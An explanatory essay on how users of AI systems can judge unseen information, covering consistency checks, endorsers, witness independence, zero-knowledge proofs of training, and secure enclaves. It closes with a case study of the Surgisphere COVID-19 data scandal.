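# How an AI user can judge whether information they cannot inspect is genuine: consistency checks, reputation and outside validation

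## What it means to verify information you cannot see

Input verification means establishing where information comes from, or that it has a stated property, without necessarily seeing all of it. People did this with signatures, seals and identity cards long before computers. It matters to AI users because they cannot see much of what an AI system depends on, such as its training data, the numerical weights that make up the model, the web pages a search tool fetched, and the notes behind an auditor's report.

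A driver's licence shows the difficulty. A doorman only needs to know whether a customer is old enough to come in, but her licence also shows her name, address, photograph and licence number. If she cut out the strip with her date of birth and handed him only that, to keep her address private, he would be right to turn her away. He believes the date on a whole licence because the photograph matches her face and the card looks like every other licence he has handled, and he can't make those checks with the strip alone.

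*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses the cut-up licence to illustrate what it calls the bundling problem. Often nobody can trust a fact without the other facts around it, so whoever wants to prove one thing has to disclose many. The paper defines input verification as being able to verify that information comes from entities the recipient trusts. This includes verifying a single attribute, such as that an event fell within a certain range of dates. Privacy makes verification harder because the more a sender hides, the less the recipient can check.

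### Consistency and reputation

*Structured Transparency Continued*, a lesson from OpenMined, a community that builds privacy software, calls the doorman's method internal consistency. The method relies on people recognising how things usually look. Someone handed a banknote made on an office printer senses that something is off even if the layout is correct. More generally, an internal consistency check tests whether the visible parts of a document or dataset fit one another and known facts.

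OpenMined has two complaints about consistency checks. A forger can fake consistency with enough effort, as counterfeit dollar bills and deepfakes show, and the checks force the sender to reveal far more than the recipient needs. These problems are connected because it is harder to make thirty details agree than three. A sender who discloses less to protect her privacy therefore also makes forgery easier.

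The other way to judge information is by its source. A well-known hospital that offers medical data can prove its identity and, as OpenMined puts it, has a brand it does not want to damage. A source's reputation is the record that leads others to trust it, and that it would lose if it were caught supplying false information. Reputation is one kind of external validation, which is any evidence of genuineness from outside the information itself, such as an audit or a test against data already known to be good. Often this evidence comes from an endorser, a third party that vouches for the information or its source. The user usually receives the endorsement as a credential, a token such as a certificate, a signature, an audit report or a citation.

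Relying on endorsers creates what Trask and colleagues call the recursive oversight problem. An auditor who inspects the data on others' behalf knows more than anyone else, and somebody has to decide whether to trust the auditor.

### Altered, issued, true

People who ask whether a file is "verified" may be asking whether someone has altered it, who issued it, or whether its contents are true. The standard tools check only for alteration and origin, but it is easy to assume that they check for truth as well.

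A hash can show whether a file has been altered. A hash function turns any digital file into a large number, always the same number for the same file, and changing one letter or pixel produces a completely different number. If a laboratory publishes the hash of a dataset, anyone with a copy can compute the copy's hash and compare the two. A match means the copy is the file that the laboratory hashed. This check is only as reliable as the channel that delivered the published hash, because an intruder who can replace a file on a website can usually replace the hash printed beside it.

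A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given file, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. The signer signs the file's hash, so a valid signature shows both that the file is unaltered and that the holder of a particular key signed it. But anyone can generate a key and claim to be Google, so organisations called certificate authorities vouch that a given public key belongs to a given name, usually a web domain. The authority signs a small file for each site, called a certificate. OpenMined simplifies this by describing the authority as keeping a big list of domain names and keys. Browsers ship with a list of authorities whose certificates they accept, and the padlock in the address bar depends on this system. So even with cryptography, checking who issued something depends on trusting someone else to vouch for them.

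Neither tool shows that a claim is true. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has designed a format for digital credentials such as licences and diplomas. According to W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Overview* (2025), all but two documents in the Verifiable Credentials family had become web standards by May 2025. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024) states: "Verifiability of a credential does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein." For example, a laboratory can sign measurements it has invented, and the signature will still be valid.

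With digital signatures and zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement about data without showing the data, a licensing office could certify that someone is over eighteen, and a doorman could accept the proof without seeing a birthday, name or address. He would have no card to inspect, so his judgement would depend entirely on whether he trusted the office that issued the proof.

### A number that passes

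Payment card numbers contain a consistency check that anyone can do by hand. The last digit is a check digit, computed from the others by a rule that the IBM scientist Hans Peter Luhn devised in the 1950s. The Wikipedia article *Luhn algorithm* uses the number 79927398713 as an example. To check it, a reader sets aside the final 3 and doubles every second digit of the remaining ten, starting with the rightmost. If doubling gives a two-digit number, the reader adds its digits together. In the original order, the results are 7, 9, 9, 4, 7, 6, 9, 7, 7 and 2, which sum to 67. The check digit must bring the total up to a multiple of ten, and 3 brings it to 70, so the number passes.

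Any single mistyped digit makes the number fail the check. The doubling step turns the ten possible digits into ten different values, so changing one digit always shifts the total by between 1 and 9, and the total is no longer a multiple of ten. The rule is excellent at catching typing mistakes, though it misses some, such as swapping a neighbouring 0 and 9, which leaves the total unchanged.

A check digit doesn't protect against a forger, who can make up ten digits, do the same calculation and add the correct digit at the end. The number will pass the check even though no bank issued it.

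### What a passed check is worth

Probability theory has a rule for how far a piece of evidence should move someone's belief:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the item is genuine before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after considering it. The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the evidence is if the item is genuine than if it is fake. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 3 to 1 become 3/4, or 75%.

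In the card number example, how much a pass tells us depends on who might have produced the number. Suppose the number is equally likely to be genuine or fake before the check. Every genuine number passes. If the fakes come from someone hitting keys at random, one in ten passes by luck, so a genuine number is ten times as likely to pass as a fake, and a pass raises the probability that the number is genuine from 50% to 91%. If they come from a forger who knows the rule, they all pass too, so a pass is equally likely either way and the probability stays at 50%.

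The figures below are illustrative. No study measured them, and all of them start from even odds.

| Evidence | How often if genuine | How often if fake | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a consistency check | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 66% |
| Fails the same check | 5% | 50% | 0.1 | 9% |
| Passes, after forgers improve | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| One endorser backs it | 60% | 5% | 12 | 92% |
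| Two independent endorsers back it | 36% | 0.25% | 144 | 99% |
| Two endorsers, one copying the other | 60% | 5% | 12 | 92% |

Passing the consistency check is weak evidence that a document is genuine, but failing it is strong evidence that the document is fake, because genuine documents rarely fail. Such checks are therefore most useful for exposing careless fakes. They become less useful as forgers improve. Once 90% of fakes pass, a pass is almost no evidence that a document is genuine, and even a failure lowers the probability that it is genuine only to 33%.

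The endorser does much better, but only because the example assumes that she backs just 5% of fakes. Forged credentials would raise that share. A forged credential is one that somebody faked, or that an endorser issued without doing the check it is supposed to record. If forgeries raised the share to 40%, the ratio would drop from 12 to 1.5 and a 92% belief would become 60%, slightly worse than the consistency check at the top of the table. Vouching is stronger evidence than consistency only when it is harder to fake.

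Assuming even odds at the start is also generous. If only one item in a hundred is genuine, the same endorsement raises the probability that an item is genuine to about 11%, and two independent endorsements raise it to 59%.

### Agreeing witnesses

The jump from 92% to 99% depends on independence, which philosophers have spent decades trying to define. The discussion began in 1946, when the American philosopher C. I. Lewis considered several unreliable witnesses who tell the same story without having spoken to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* reproduces his argument. One such report confirms very little, but agreement among several can make the story highly probable, because there are so many possible false stories that two witnesses who give false reports would hardly ever tell the same one.

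A made-up example shows how much agreement between witnesses can raise confidence in a story. Suppose each witness independently tells the truth one time in ten, and otherwise picks at random among a thousand equally plausible false stories. Two witnesses both tell the truth in 1% of cases. Both tell false stories in 81% of cases, but those stories match only one time in a thousand, so the witnesses agree on a false story in just 0.081% of cases. When they agree, the story is therefore true about 92% of the time, compared with 10% for a single report.

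This reasoning works only if the witnesses have not conferred. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, quotes Lewis's warning that if agreement counted regardless, unreliable reporters would serve the truth whenever they "got together and fudged their stories into agreement". Olsson defines reports as independent if, once we know the fact, one report does not change the probability of the other. If we already know that Robert owns a gun, learning what Peter said must not change how likely Helen is to report the gun. Independent reports may still be correlated because both respond to the same fact, so hearing one honest witness should make us expect the next to say the same. We can multiply 12 by 12 only if the reports are independent in this sense.

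Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, use a murder story to show two ways sources can fail to be independent. One source reports that the killer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The reports fit together, but that is weak evidence if the three sources had a chance to confer. It is just as weak if all three saw only the jacket, and two of them inferred the knife or the affair and reported that instead. The second case is easier to miss because nobody lied or colluded. Three articles that each draw their own conclusions from one press release have the same defect.

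Sources can depend on each other to different degrees. A witness who only copies another adds nothing, a result that Olsson credits to the philosopher Alvin Goldman. But Olsson also thinks that a slight influence weakens the effect of agreement without cancelling it, as the endorsers in the table show. If the second endorser copies the first half of the time and otherwise checks for herself, her backing raises belief from 92% to about 95%. If she copies one time in ten, belief reaches 98%. A reader who doesn't know how much copying went on can't tell which figure applies. This uncertainty makes laundered reputation effective, because a false claim passes through sources more credible than its origin and each repetition looks like a new witness.

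Agreement among independent witnesses is evidence only if the witnesses have some credibility of their own. Laurence BonJour, another American philosopher, argued in 1985 that enough agreement would establish their story even if no single witness had any credibility. Lewis had denied this, and Olsson proved Lewis right within standard probability theory. A witness whose word carries no information is as likely to tell the story when it is false as when it is true, so her likelihood ratio is 1. Multiplying the ratios of any number of such witnesses still gives 1. Bovens and Hartmann's model also requires a useful source to report a thing more often when it is true than when it is false. OpenMined reaches a similar view from an engineering perspective, writing that "You cannot invent trust out of nowhere", though a community can take small amounts of it and scale them up.

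Some philosophers dispute the conclusions others have drawn from the proof. Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, examines it using a different model of coherence, based on how well claims explain each other. The encyclopedia reports his conclusion that BonJour's defeat is an artefact of the probabilistic framework. Roche, in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, grants that witnesses need some individual credibility but denies that this defeats the coherence theory of justification. (Olsson wrote the encyclopedia entry, which calls Lewis "provably right", so it should not count as independent support for Olsson's proof.) The dispute matters less for someone judging a dataset or an audit report than it does in philosophy, because that person is asking how often fakes look like the item being judged,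 which is a question about rates.

Bovens and Hartmann, and Olsson separately, proved that no general measure of coherence guarantees that the more coherent of two sets of reports is the more probable, even when the sources are independent and partly credible. A user therefore cannot treat a dossier's coherence score as the probability that the dossier is genuine. Incoherence is still a useful warning sign, as the 9% in the table would suggest.

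### Four people at the door

An AI user can inspect less than the doorman, who could at least hold the licence. What the user can still check depends on their position.

A researcher who trains a model on hospital records that she may use but not open has almost nothing to test for consistency. She can learn who owns the data from a signature, but to judge whether the records are what the owner claims, she has to rely on outside evidence: the owner's reputation, reviews by earlier users of the dataset, or a trial of her trained model on data she already trusts.

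The customer of an AI service sees answers and perhaps an audit report, but the report may accurately describe a model that he is not using. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, call this the edit problem: if whoever stores a piece of information changes it before passing it on, the recipient cannot tell. They propose a trusted registry of models and audits, together with cryptographic evidence that the customer's predictions come from the model in the registry. A published hash of the model's weights is not enough on its own, because the weights are on the provider's machine and the customer cannot compute the hash himself. He also needs an attestation, which is a signed statement by hardware or software about what it is running, and a reason to trust the hardware.

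Consistency checks may work worst on an AI system's answer, even though the reader can see all of it. Language models write fluent, orderly prose whether they are right or wrong, so a correct answer is only slightly more likely to be coherent than a wrong one. Psychologists distinguish vigilance towards content from vigilance towards the source, and a reader can judge little from the content here unless she already knows the subject. The answer's citations serve as credentials that she can follow, but this takes time that many readers hoped to save by asking.

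The fourth reader is a model working from pages that a search tool retrieved. The padlock applied to the connection between the search tool and the website, and the model receives text, perhaps with an address attached. If five pages agree, the model may not be able to tell from the text alone whether five people investigated or four copied the fifth. In the table's terms, it has to choose between 12 and a much larger number, and most of the evidence for that choice is on pages it has not retrieved.

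## A hospital dataset that may be used but not opened

In an example from OpenMined, a researcher can choose from 635 sellers who claim to hold data on breast cancer. Each charges $10 a day for training a model on its data, but none lets her look at the records, because they are private. Anybody could join the network, invent a dataset and collect the fee.

About 40 of the owners are well-known hospitals, whose signatures she has reason to trust. Renting from all 40 would cost her $400 a day. The other 595 are strangers who can also sign, but their signatures only show that today's seller holds the same key as yesterday's. If she ignores all 595, she loses whatever good data they have, and a small honest clinic never finds its first customer.

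### Reviews from people who tried the data

OpenMined proposes a way for strangers to earn a reputation. Owner 346 lets the first user train a model for free. The user tests the model on a dataset she already trusts, perhaps one from a hospital. If the model does well, she publishes a review, "The dataset worked", signed with her private key. She can attach cryptographic proof that she ran the analysis and got the accuracy she reports. Later users read the review, try the data and sign the same statement, and the dataset's price should rise as signatures accumulate. OpenMined offers this as an idea to inspire further work and reports no test of it.

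The trial is the strongest part of the proposal. If owner 346 had filled a table with random numbers, a model trained on it would learn nothing about tumours and fail on real patients. But a model can also do well because the task is easy, so the researcher needs a comparison. She could train one model on trusted data alone and another with 346's data added, then see whether the second makes fewer mistakes.

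A more careful fraud would pass. If the trusted dataset is public, owner 346 may have copied it. The model would then train on the same cases she uses to test it, and its score would be misleadingly high. She needs test records that no seller has seen to catch this.

Later signatures also add less evidence than the first. If ten people train a model on the same copied data and test it on the same public dataset, the copied data will pass all ten times. The nine extra reviews make it unlikely that the first reviewer lied or made a mistake, but they add almost no evidence about whether the records come from real patients.

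### How a dishonest owner collects good reviews

Signing keys are free to make, so Owner 500 can generate a thousand of them and sign a thousand glowing reviews. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many. One of his fake users can even take the free first trial, so that no outsider ever tests the data.

When dataset owners can easily write their own reviews, having many good ones can count against them. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 90% of fraudulent owners have ten or more good reviews because they fake them, while only 30% of honest newcomers have had enough customers to get that many. The likelihood ratio is one third, so having ten or more good reviews lowers the probability that a dataset is genuine from 50% to 25%.

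To deal with fake reviewers, OpenMined suggests looking at how each one is connected to people the researcher knows, much as LinkedIn shows first-degree and second-degree contacts. A reviewer with no connection to anyone she knows is probably fake. This makes the attack harder, because invented accounts can link to one another freely but need a real person to accept a link before they connect to her. Counting steps alone is not enough, though, because if three careless acquaintances of acquaintances accept links from owner 500's accounts, all thousand accounts are within a few steps of her. She would do better to limit how much weight can pass through each real person, so that the thousand accounts share the influence of three. Either way, the rule disadvantages honest reviewers from places where she knows nobody.

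Links don't help against reviewers who are real and well connected but dishonest. Two owners could praise each other's data, or an owner could refund the fee in return for a good review. The cryptographic proof of accuracy makes collusion harder, since the reviewer has to produce a model that reaches the stated score. But he could train that model on good data from elsewhere and credit owner 346. To prevent this, the proof would also have to cover which data he used.

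An owner can also rent out a good dataset until honest, signed reviews accumulate and the price goes up, then replace the data with junk. The existing reviews would then describe data that is no longer there.

The scheme also needs at least one trusted dataset to begin with. Without it, the first user can't tell whether their model is any good. OpenMined asks whether it was just lucky that a hospital had similar data for comparison, and its fallback is endorsements through the social network. For a rare disease that no known hospital has studied, those endorsements would not be based on any test.

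A published hash of the data helps only with the swap. If every review includes the hash, the reviews apply only to that version of the dataset. Fake and bribed reviewers can include the hash as easily as honest ones, and the hash doesn't provide the missing trusted dataset. The hash also changes when an honest hospital adds this month's patients, and the hospital then has to persuade users that the old reviews still apply.

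Even against swapping, the hash only partly protects the researcher, because she can't compute it herself. The owner could keep showing the old hash while her model trains on junk data. She needs evidence that her model trained on the data that was hashed, which a zero-knowledge proof or a secure enclave could provide.

### Over 18, signed by the state

In a zero-knowledge proof, the prover begins with a commitment, a number that fixes the hidden data without revealing them. The two sides agree on a statement about the committed data, and the prover then proves it.

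A plain hash is a poor commitment when the data are easy to guess. A century has only about 36,500 dates, so a doorman given the hash of a date of birth could hash them all and find the match. To prevent this, a commitment hashes the data together with a long, secret random number.

A customer at a bar might need to prove the statement "the state has signed my age, and it is at least 18". A simple version of the proof needs only hashes and one signature. Suppose the customer is 26. The licensing office picks a long random number, hashes it, then hashes each result in turn, for 26 hashes in total. It signs the final number, which is the commitment, and gives her the signed number and the random number she will start the proof from.

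At the door, her phone hashes the starting number 8 times and shows the doorman the result and the signed number. His device hashes that result 18 more times. If the final result matches the number the state signed, she is at least 18.

A good proof system has three properties, and the bar shows what each means:

- **Completeness:** an honest prover with a true statement can always convince an honest checker. Any adult can do this calculation, whatever her age.
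- **Soundness:** a cheat with a false statement succeeds only with negligible probability. The office hashed a 17-year-old's number just 17 times, so he would need a number that comes one step before his starting number. Nobody knows how to run a good hash function backwards to find one.
- **Zero knowledge:** the checker learns nothing except that the statement is true. The doorman can't tell whether the customer is 26 or 60, because the number he receives looks random in both cases.

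The hash version doesn't quite meet the last property, because the customer shows the same signed number every night and two doormen who compared the numbers they saw could recognise her. With a full zero-knowledge proof, she avoids this by proving that she has a signed number without showing it. Cryptographers define the property strictly. A checker who knew only that the statement was true must be able to produce a convincing imitation of the whole exchange by himself, which means the real exchange taught him nothing else.

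Soundness applies to the statement, not to the person presenting it. A 16-year-old girl could pass an age check with her adult sister's phone, and a licence carries a photograph to prevent this kind of borrowing. OpenMined also imagines private keys that belong to groups, such as everyone of legal drinking age. If all adults held copies of one key, a single leaked copy would let any teenager in the country pass as an adult.

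To prove a statement about a long computation, the prover turns the computation into equations between polynomials, and the checker tests them at random points. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. In *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025), the checker picks from about 2^254 points, so a false equation has almost no chance of passing. The checker can therefore verify the computation without repeating it. Producing the proof takes much more work than the original computation, which is the main obstacle to using such proofs for AI training.

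### Proofs about training data

For a trained model, the statement replaces the customer's age with a dataset and a training method. Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, write it as three conditions:

C_D = Com(D; ρ), C_M = Com(M; r), M = Train(D)

D is the hidden dataset, M is the hidden model, and C_D and C_M are the public commitments to them, made with the secret random numbers ρ and r. The last condition requires that running the stated training method on the committed data gives exactly the committed model. With such a proof, owner 346 could no longer show a commitment to one dataset and train on another.

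ZKBoost does this for XGBoost, a popular method for tables of records. XGBoost builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. Re-running the training inside a proof would take too much computation, so ZKBoost checks the finished trees. It sends every record through each tree, rebuilds the totals at each branch, and confirms that each split was the best available. Melissaris and colleagues tested it on three datasets, including one on breast cancer. They had to replace ordinary computer arithmetic, which can give slightly different results on different machines, with a fixed-precision version. With this change, XGBoost's accuracy stayed within 1% of the standard version's.

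They also found soundness gaps in earlier proof systems. These systems calculate with numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, and a dishonest prover can push a value past the limit so that a wrong answer looks right. Soundness is a theorem about a design, so a user who relies on it is also trusting that an endorser has checked the design and the code.

Proofs about neural networks are harder to produce because training changes the weights many thousands of times. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that VeriML, an early system, needed 16.7 seconds to prove a computation that took 1.5 seconds on a small image network. Checking the proof took 1.2 seconds, only 0.3 seconds less than redoing the computation, but the checker did not need to see the data. The training method does not stay secret, because the checker has to know which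 procedure the proof covers.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, compiled performance figures for later systems. Kaizen takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image network with 10 million weights. At that rate, ten thousand steps would take more than three months, and many current language models are hundreds of times larger. Speeds vary greatly between systems, and the 2025 framework paper reports that zkDL proves a step in under a second on a network of similar size. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, still consider such methods usually too slow to be practical.

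In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) claim 17 to 31 seconds per step for a form of fine-tuning (further training of an existing language model) that adjusts only a small set of added weights. The paper has long passages on unrelated subjects such as Wi-Fi sensing, and I would not rely on its figures until somebody reproduces them.

Liang and colleagues reduce the computation by proving only a test result, not the training. The trainer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses the test texts, and the trainer proves the model's score on them. Because the weights are fixed before anyone picks the test, the trainer can't prepare for it. The same order would improve the dataset reviews. A reviewer could commit to her model, let a sceptic choose the cases, and then prove the model's accuracy on them. Owner 346 could not have copied those cases in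 advance. But this kind of proof doesn't show which data the model learned from, and Liang and colleagues warn against reading their certificate as a guarantee of provenance. Their times are also estimates, added up from separate measurements of the parts of the calculation.

Liu and Sharma's system covers the training data but does not prove every step. It records a fingerprint of the weights and a hash of the data at each step, then replays a random sample of steps to see whether they give the recorded result. Spot checks catch large frauds better than small ones. If the system replayed one step in a hundred, the replays would miss a trainer who cheated on 500 steps less than 1% of the time, but would miss one who cheated on 10 steps about 90% of the time. The fingerprints are meant to make small changes harder to hide. In the fast version, a tamper-resistant program on the trainer's own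 machine signs the record, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge or alter its behaviour.

The table compares these costs, using figures from Liang and colleagues for the first four systems and from Liu and Sharma for the last.

| System | What it checks | Weights in the model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues' 2023 system | Training of a simple statistical model | 1,000 | 10 minutes, after an hour to commit |
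| ZKAudit | One training step of an image model | 3.5 million | 5.5 minutes |
| Kaizen | One training step of an image model | 10 million | 15 minutes |
| zkLLMPoT | One test of a finished language model | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds, after 2 to 3.5 minutes to commit |
| Training Witnesses | Records of every step, with some replays | 2 billion | Up to 19% more training time |

Systems that handle billions of weights prove less or require more trust. A full proof of training is much closer to practical use for a small statistical model trained on a hospital's table of patients.

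ZKPROV is designed for hospital data. A hospital signs a description of its dataset, including a hash that covers every record. The model's provider fine-tunes a language model, subtracts the old weights from the new ones, and multiplies the difference by a list of numbers derived from its commitments to the signed description. The proof shows that the hospital's signature is valid and that the provider did this arithmetic correctly.

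Namazi and colleagues claim that a valid proof implies that the hospital's data influenced the model, but their soundness argument only rules out forged signatures and false arithmetic. A provider who holds the signed dataset could fine-tune on different records, do the same arithmetic on the resulting weights, and produce a proof that passes, because no step checks where the change in the weights came from. It is also unclear how long a proof takes to make, since one table lists about 1.5 seconds and another lists 122 seconds.

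Proofs can also restore some of the consistency checks that the researcher lost when the owner hid the data. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZKAudit, which works in two stages. First, the provider commits to the data and the model's weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later request a calculation on the committed material, and the provider returns the result with a proof that it is correct. The researcher could ask how many patients are over 65, whether any record appears twice, or whether any tumour has a negative diameter, without seeing any patient's record. Trask and colleagues suggest that an owner could also prove whether a dataset has already been used in another experiment. As with other consistency checks, she would learn more from a bad answer than from a good one.

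### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave avoids most of the computation a proof requires by relying on hardware. It is a protected area inside a processor, designed to stop the rest of the machine, and whoever runs it, from reading or changing what happens there. OpenMined's *Accelerating deployment of healthcare ai by 1000x* describes a system from the University of California, San Francisco, that uses Intel's SGX enclaves to test algorithms on hospital data. The enclave protects the data from the algorithm's developer and the algorithm from the hospital.

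A distant user can't see whether an enclave is running the right program, so the chip provides a remote attestation. The chip hashes the program as it loads and signs the hash with its own key, which the manufacturer has certified. The user checks the signature, then compares the hash with that of the program she expected. If they match, she can send her algorithm over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.

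This could complete the partial remedy against swapped data. Owner 346 would load the dataset into an enclave running a program that the researcher has inspected. The program hashes the data, trains her model on them, and returns the model with an attested statement of the hash. If the hash matches the one in the reviews, she has trained on the dataset that the reviewers tried. The processor trains the model once, at close to normal speed, and doesn't have to construct a long proof.

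Users of the San Francisco system have to trust Intel's chips and the keys inside them, although OpenMined calls it a zero-trust environment. In 2025, researchers published physical attacks that compromised attestation keys, and anyone who extracts such a key can sign attestations for programs that never ran in an enclave. This matters most when the stranger selling the data also owns the machine. The researcher would be safer if a cloud company with its own reputation ran the hardware, but would then rely on another endorser.

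### Signed records can still be wrong

If the licensing office types the wrong year of birth, a 16-year-old can prove that the state has signed her age as 18. The proof is sound because it only shows what the state signed. Namazi and colleagues' security argument for hospital data also relies on the signer, since it assumes that the authority is honest and authenticates genuine datasets.

Suppose a clerk at one of the 40 hospitals spends a year recording benign tumours as malignant. The hospital signs the records, the hash matches, and a full proof of training confirms that the model learned from exactly those records. An enclave would attest to the same thing. The model still learns the clerk's mistake, because these checks can establish that a hospital signed the records and that the model used them, but not that the records describe the patients correctly.

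The trial on outside data could reveal the clerk's mistake, because a model trained on her records would call too many benign tumours malignant. The trial would miss it if the hospital that supplied the trusted dataset had made the same mistake.

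## Surgisphere: a medical database trusted unseen

In May 2020, readers of two leading medical journals had to judge a hospital database from a few pages of tables. Unlike the researcher choosing a breast cancer dataset, they couldn't train a model on the records they weren't allowed to open. The database belonged to Surgisphere, an Illinois company that the surgeon Sapan Desai had founded in 2008 to market medical textbooks. By 2020 it called itself a healthcare analytics firm and claimed to have the medical records of 100 million patients from 1,200 hospitals and institutions, according to International Business Times' *Study That Found Hydroxychloroquine Dangerous To Coronavirus Patients Withdrawn, Underlying Data Questioned*. Desai's spokesperson later said the company had 11 employees.

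### Two papers and a halted trial

The database first attracted attention in April 2020 through a preprint, a paper posted before peer review. According to *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19*, Desai and his co-authors reported that 0.7% of Covid-19 patients who took ivermectin, a drug against parasites, had died, compared with 18.6% of those who did not. Several Latin American health bodies recommended ivermectin partly because of this preprint.

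On 1 May the New England Journal of Medicine published *Cardiovascular Disease, Drug Therapy, and Mortality in Covid-19* (2020), by Desai, the Boston cardiologist Mandeep Mehra and three others. It covered 8,910 patients in 169 hospitals on three continents. The main finding was reassuring, since two common types of blood pressure drug did not appear to raise the risk of dying from Covid-19.

The Lancet published a much larger study on 22 May. Mehra, Desai, Frank Ruschitzka and Amit Patel described 96,032 patients in 671 hospitals on six continents. Of these patients, 14,888 had taken the malaria drugs hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine, according to FDAnews' *Lancet, NEJM Retract COVID-19 Studies for Suspect Data*. The paper linked the drugs to about 30% more deaths. In a press release from Brigham and Women's Hospital, where he worked, Mehra also reported four times as many serious heart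 rhythm disturbances.

Health authorities acted within days. The World Health Organization (WHO) stopped recruiting patients for the hydroxychloroquine arm of Solidarity, its trial in more than 400 hospitals. The British medicines regulator asked researchers to pause recruitment for all hydroxychloroquine trials in the country, and France halted trials and changed its treatment advice.

### Endorsers who had not seen the data

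A reader of the Lancet paper could count several endorsers: the journal, its peer reviewers, a Harvard professor who was the lead author, and a famous hospital that promoted the result. The professor had just published a study from the same database in another top journal.

But only Surgisphere could open the database, as The Scientist reported in *Disputed Hydroxychloroquine Study Brings Scrutiny to Surgisphere*. In *Retraction*, Mehra, Desai and colleagues (2020) withdrew the New England Journal paper and admitted that not all the authors had been able to see the raw data. The journals relied on the authors, who relied on Desai's company. The endorsements were therefore much weaker evidence than their number suggested, like the endorser in the first section who copies another.

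Mehra told BuzzFeed News through a spokesperson that his team had used Surgisphere "in the absence of a large, robust and publicly available dataset". The lack of a public dataset explains why he wanted such data, but it is no reason to think that Surgisphere's data were real.

This is a case of laundered reputation, because a claim that few doctors would have accepted from an 11-person company reached them under the names of Harvard and The Lancet. Readers also assumed that the co-authors had checked the data before putting their names to the claim. The co-authors had not done so, though they later said they had acted in good faith.

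Readers also had less reason to check the conclusion because it was unsurprising. In StatsChat's *Austral….asia?* (2020), Thomas Lumley, a biostatistician at the University of Auckland, wrote that most people who pay attention to Lancet papers already believed it.

### What outsiders found in the published tables

James Watson, a statistician at a tropical medicine unit in Thailand run with Oxford University, was among the researchers who asked for the data. Mehra replied that Surgisphere's agreements with governments, countries and hospitals did not allow sharing. The authors also declined to name the hospitals.

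The critics therefore worked from the published figures. On 28 May, six days after the paper appeared, Watson and colleagues (2020) listed ten problems in *Concerns regarding the statistical analysis and data integrity*, an open letter to the authors and The Lancet's editor. The letter had 146 signatories when Mahase reported on it in *Covid-19* for the BMJ on 2 June, and a later version had 201. A second letter, *Expression of concern regarding data integrity and results*, made similar comparisons for the New England Journal paper.

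Some complaints were about method, such as poor adjustment for how ill patients were when they received the drugs. The most damaging ones compared Surgisphere's figures with public counts.

| Country | Surgisphere's figure | Public figure |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, patients | 609 in five hospitals by 14 April | 263 in hospital nationally, reported on 10 April |
| Australia, deaths | 73 in five hospitals by 21 April | 67 nationally by 21 April |
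| Turkey, patients | 346 in three hospitals by 15 March | 191 confirmed cases nationally by 18 March |
| United Kingdom, patients | 706 in seven hospitals by 15 March | No London borough above 100 confirmed cases |

The Turkish comparison is the strongest. Three hospitals can't have admitted 346 patients with confirmed infections when the whole country had confirmed only 191 infections three days later. The British comparison is nearly as strong, because Surgisphere's seven hospitals would have averaged about 101 patients each when a large share of the country's hospital patients were in London.

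Lumley took the Australian figure of 263 from a newspaper interview, and it may count only people in hospital at that moment, since a government report put total admissions at 752 by 12 April. Even by that total, Surgisphere's five hospitals would have treated about four in five of the country's hospital patients. *Questions over WHO decision to pause global hydroxychloroquine trial* (Tsirtsakis, 2020) gives Johns Hopkins University's count of 67 Australian deaths, only six fewer than Surgisphere's. Late reporting could explain that gap, but not how five hospitals recorded every death in a country where many hospitals and nursing homes had reported some.

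Watson and colleagues also found figures that were possible but hard to believe. According to the data, Surgisphere's hospitals had treated nearly 25% of Covid-19 patients in Africa, recorded 40% of the deaths, and had electronic monitoring that could detect an irregular heartbeat lasting six seconds. In Australia, 49 patients had supposedly received chloroquine and 50 hydroxychloroquine, although chloroquine was hard to obtain there and needed special authorisation.

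One of their checks needed no outside facts. The paper gave a 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values, for the drugs' effect on deaths. Its width depends mainly on how many people died, and more deaths make it narrower. The critics worked backwards from the interval for Australia and found that it implied about twice as many deaths as the paper reported.

### A correction that added up

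The Lancet published a correction on 29 May. A hospital that had described itself as "Australasian" should have been counted under Asia, so the number of Australian patients fell from 609 to 63 and the number of Asian patients rose from 7,555 to 8,101. Both changes are 546, so the total stayed the same.

Lumley then asked where this hospital could be. Papua New Guinea had confirmed only eight cases and Timor-Leste 24. A large Covid-19 hospital near Jakarta had roughly enough patients, but he doubted that it would call itself Australasian or would have joined a new American database during a pandemic. He also found it odd that a company could sign a data contract with a hospital without knowing which country's laws applied.

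The correction also replaced a table that Watson and colleagues had found suspiciously uniform. In the original table, for example, the share of patients who had received antiviral drugs was between 38.4% and 40.8% on every continent. The authors said the figures came from a preliminary analysis that matched and weighted patients to make groups comparable. Matching and weighting could produce such uniformity, so the original table is weaker evidence of fabrication than it first appeared.

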